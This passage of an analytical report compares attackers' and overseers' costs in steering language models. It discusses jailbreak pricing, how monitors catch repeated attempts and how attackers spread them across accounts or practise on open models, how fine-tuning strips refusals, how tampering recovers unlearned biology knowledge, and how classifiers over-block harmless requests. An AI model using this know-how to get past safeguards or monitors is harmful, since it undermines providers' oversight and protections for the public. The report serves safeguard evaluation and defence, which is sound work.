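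The second term is easier to work with. An evaluator could report the length of the shortest program found that brings a model to a given score on a dangerous task. For the ten harmful examples that undid a model's refusals, that length might be 4,000 bits plus the size of the script, assuming 200 tokens per example and two bits per token when encoded with the model. A short program would be evidence that the ability is easy to elicit, but a long one might only mean that the evaluator had searched badly.

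Program length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. The 13 numbers came from tens of thousands of answers that a computer could mark automatically. Many dangerous tasks have no automatic marking, so most people might be unable to find a program of a few hundred bits even if one exists.

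## What the cost difference means for overseers and attackers

Attackers and overseers can both use small inputs to change a model's behaviour a great deal. Attackers may still have an advantage, because they need only one input that makes the model misbehave in a useful way, while overseers need it to behave well on every input that matters.

### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a model behaves correctly on 99.9% of requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the model would have to behave correctly on about 99.995% of requests. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take almost 60,000 test requests without a failure.

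Real requests often aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 requests come from ten customers, who each send one question 100 times to a model with greedy decoding. Each question either always fails or never does, so there are only ten independent chances of failure, and the chance of at least one failure falls to about 1%. The expected number of failures is still one per 1,000 requests, because a question that fails will fail all 100 times.

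This arithmetic describes accidental failures better than deliberate attacks. An attacker doesn't pick requests at random, can learn from each refusal, and can reuse and share a prompt once it works reliably. A failure rate of 0.1% on ordinary requests is therefore a poor predictor of how often a deliberate attack will succeed.

Multiplying probabilities can also work against an attacker who needs several successes. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot needs only one. But someone who needs answers to 20 linked questions, each with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, has a 12% chance of getting all 20 at the first attempt. The attacker can retry the failures, although on a hosted model every retry gives the provider another chance to notice. Evaluators therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful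 requests.

### What each party can change

The inputs available to an attacker depend on who runs the model:

| Party | Inputs | Screening and logging | Reversing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Prompts | The provider can filter and log exchanges and suspend accounts | The effect lasts only while the text stays in the prompt, and the provider can block prompts that work |
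| Fine-tuning customer | Prompts and training examples | The provider can also screen the training data and test the resulting model | The provider can withdraw the fine-tuned model |
| Holder of open weights | Prompts, steering vectors, fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights | None, unless the holder adds some | The developer cannot recall or repair the copies |
| Developer | All of these, plus the choice of pretraining data | Its own internal controls | Possible on a hosted model, but not on copies of published weights |

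Providers of hosted models combine several safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and trust-based access. A provider can also offer one model with different levels of protection, as Anthropic does with the two products described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

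Fine-tuning services give customers more control over a model, and the UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they may add vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate. The institute explains that anyone can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any extra monitors. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can do the same.

Developers and deployers can correct a model with small inputs, as Zhang and colleagues did when they restored refusals with a single example. But a correction has to work on every input that matters, including prompts that attackers write after seeing the correction. It also helps only where the overseer still controls the model.

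### Useful answers from a jailbroken model

An attacker needs output that is coherent and correct as well as compliant, and crude methods often fail to produce it. Strong steering vectors produce gibberish, and the models that Halloran fine-tuned to stop refusing also made far more false statements.

More skilled attacks do much less damage to the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks made models worse at the attacker's task, a loss called the "jailbreak tax". But according to PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that jailbroken frontier models lose little capability. The need for useful output therefore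 protects against careless attackers more than skilled ones.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

A short jailbreak can still take a long time to find. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic techniques and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four frontier models and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

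Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked across all the domains tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 estimate applies to one search method. The main figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, involving an expert yielded about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A well-funded group could also afford far more than $14,000, and would pay only once for a jailbreak it could reuse until the provider blocked it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, so another toolkit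 might give different prices.

The effort of finding a jailbreak can also be measured in expert time. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, but the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two leading models released six months apart. The Decoder reports that the institute later needed six hours to bypass GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the differences to how much developers invest in safeguards.

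Searching for a jailbreak also risks detection. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has less than a 1% chance of making 500 attempts unnoticed. Repeated attempts raise the chance of detection just as they raise the chance of success, and the overseer needs only one detection. Attackers can weaken this defence by spreading attempts over many accounts, or by practising on an open model first if the jailbreak transfers to the hosted one.

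Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that providers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find, which delays fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes a new classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would need 69 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and the blocked attempts would give the provider a good deal of evidence of the attack.

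Strict screening blocks harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose ten requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, more than 100 for every harmful one it catches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless uses because the company chose a wide safety margin. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company had already cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. An overseer who has to keep the model useful has a much harder task than one who can block every doubtful request.

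### Tampering as a stress test

A search for prompts can miss a model's worst behaviour. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing models under harsher conditions than users can create, and compares this to designing a building for several times its expected load. An evaluator who can change activations or weights may expose an ability that no known prompt brings out.

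Their main experiment applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here about biology with possible harmful uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which included changing activations, fine-tuning and deleting some of the weights. Each attack had to work across many questions, so an input that only forced one particular answer would not count.

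The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. For each unlearning method, it shows results for the version that best combined removing biology knowledge with preserving general ability.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
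| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous topics | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An overseer who tested circuit breaking only with prompt attacks would have concluded that it had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model it produced scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original. A single weight update based on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

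The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using LoRA and one changing all the weights, matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, because it would have underestimated the institute's prompts on the other five models.

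Fine-tuning also took less computing. Che and colleagues report 1 to 16 forward passes through the model for fine-tuning, 600 for changes to activations and between 630 and 25,600 for automated prompt searches. The fine-tuning and activation attacks also needed as many backward passes as forward passes, to calculate gradients. These counts are only a rough guide to the computing and effort involved. A whole batch of training examples counts as one pass, and a handwritten prompt counts as zero despite the human effort. The counts also don't match the paper's list of settings, in which some fine-tuning runs have up to 50 steps.

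Tampering results also helped predict which models would be vulnerable to prompts. Four prompt attacks predicted a model's worst result with a correlation of 0.77, and combining prompt and tampering attacks raised it to 0.83. All 65 models came from the same original model, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models might suggest. Success at recovering answers to one biology test also only weakly predicted performance on another.

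A successful tampering attack shows what an attacker can do with an open-weight model. If the model is hosted, the attack shows that the model still has the ability, but not that any prompt can elicit it. On a model protected by circuit breaking, tampering scored 66% and the best prompt scored 28%, so an evaluator who used the tampering score for a hosted version would overstate the danger from its users.

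### Testing open weights before release

Tests of an open model as released can miss what it will do after fine-tuning. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not involve tampering. By contrast, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its open model gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025.

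The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. A round of reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving general ability. They then trained the model to answer biology questions using web searches, and separately trained it on cybersecurity challenges.

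The released model scored zero on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above human experts. A test that counted only refusals would have made the released model look safe without measuring its knowledge. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It performed about as well as o3 on external biology tests and worse in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned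 model did not reach the High level in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, because developers can do little about an open model after releasing it. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune the other models, so comparing them with the fine-tuned gpt-oss probably exaggerates how much the release adds.

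Like any search, OpenAI's could have missed a better method. OpenAI used its strongest training techniques, but attackers can keep trying new ones for as long as copies of the weights exist. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

These experiments show that removing a model's refusals takes much less effort than improving its abilities, a difference that a count of training examples can hide. Ten examples were enough to remove refusals in the earlier attacks. Wallace and colleagues allowed a far larger budget for improving their model's abilities, but the model still scored below o3 on most of the tests. Low-effort steering is therefore most useful to an attacker when the model already has the dangerous ability.

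### How far the attacker's advantage goes

The case for a general attacker advantage is strongest when attackers can choose among models. If one provider's safeguards hold, an attacker can try a provider with weaker ones or download an open model. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the best closed models may therefore delay misuse by only a few months unless developers also find a way to protect open models. The institute argues that such a delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

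The case against starts from the fact that an attacker who finds an input may not be able to use it. Hosted models can have several layers of screening, which even a small input must pass, and providers can monitor the attacker's search and block the inputs it finds. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade, was until recently pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Attacks in FAR.AI's tests cost from $58 to more than $14,000, which shows that the attacker's costs depend heavily on the provider's choices.

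The evidence supports a clear advantage for attackers on open models that already have a dangerous ability, but not on all hosted models. For hosted models, the outcome depends on how much the provider spends on safeguards, how many false alarms its users will tolerate and whether an attacker can get similar help elsewhere.

Only a few experiments compare different kinds of input on the same model and behaviour:

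| Comparison | Behaviour | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, activations and fine-tuning | Recovering suppressed biology knowledge | Versions of Llama-3-8B | Che and colleagues |
| Prompt tokens and activations | Producing an exact random string | The smallest Pythia | Fort |
| Examples in the prompt and steering strength | Giving answers that match a persona | Llama-3.1-8B and others | Bigelow and colleagues |
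| Training that damages safety and training that repairs it | Answering harmful requests | Small Llama and Qwen models | Guo and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |

Only the experiments on damage and repair measure the attacker's and the overseer's inputs in the same unit. Direct requests are only a small part of an overseer's concerns. FAR.AI gives prices only for the attacker's side. It credits the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment, but doesn't estimate what that investment cost.
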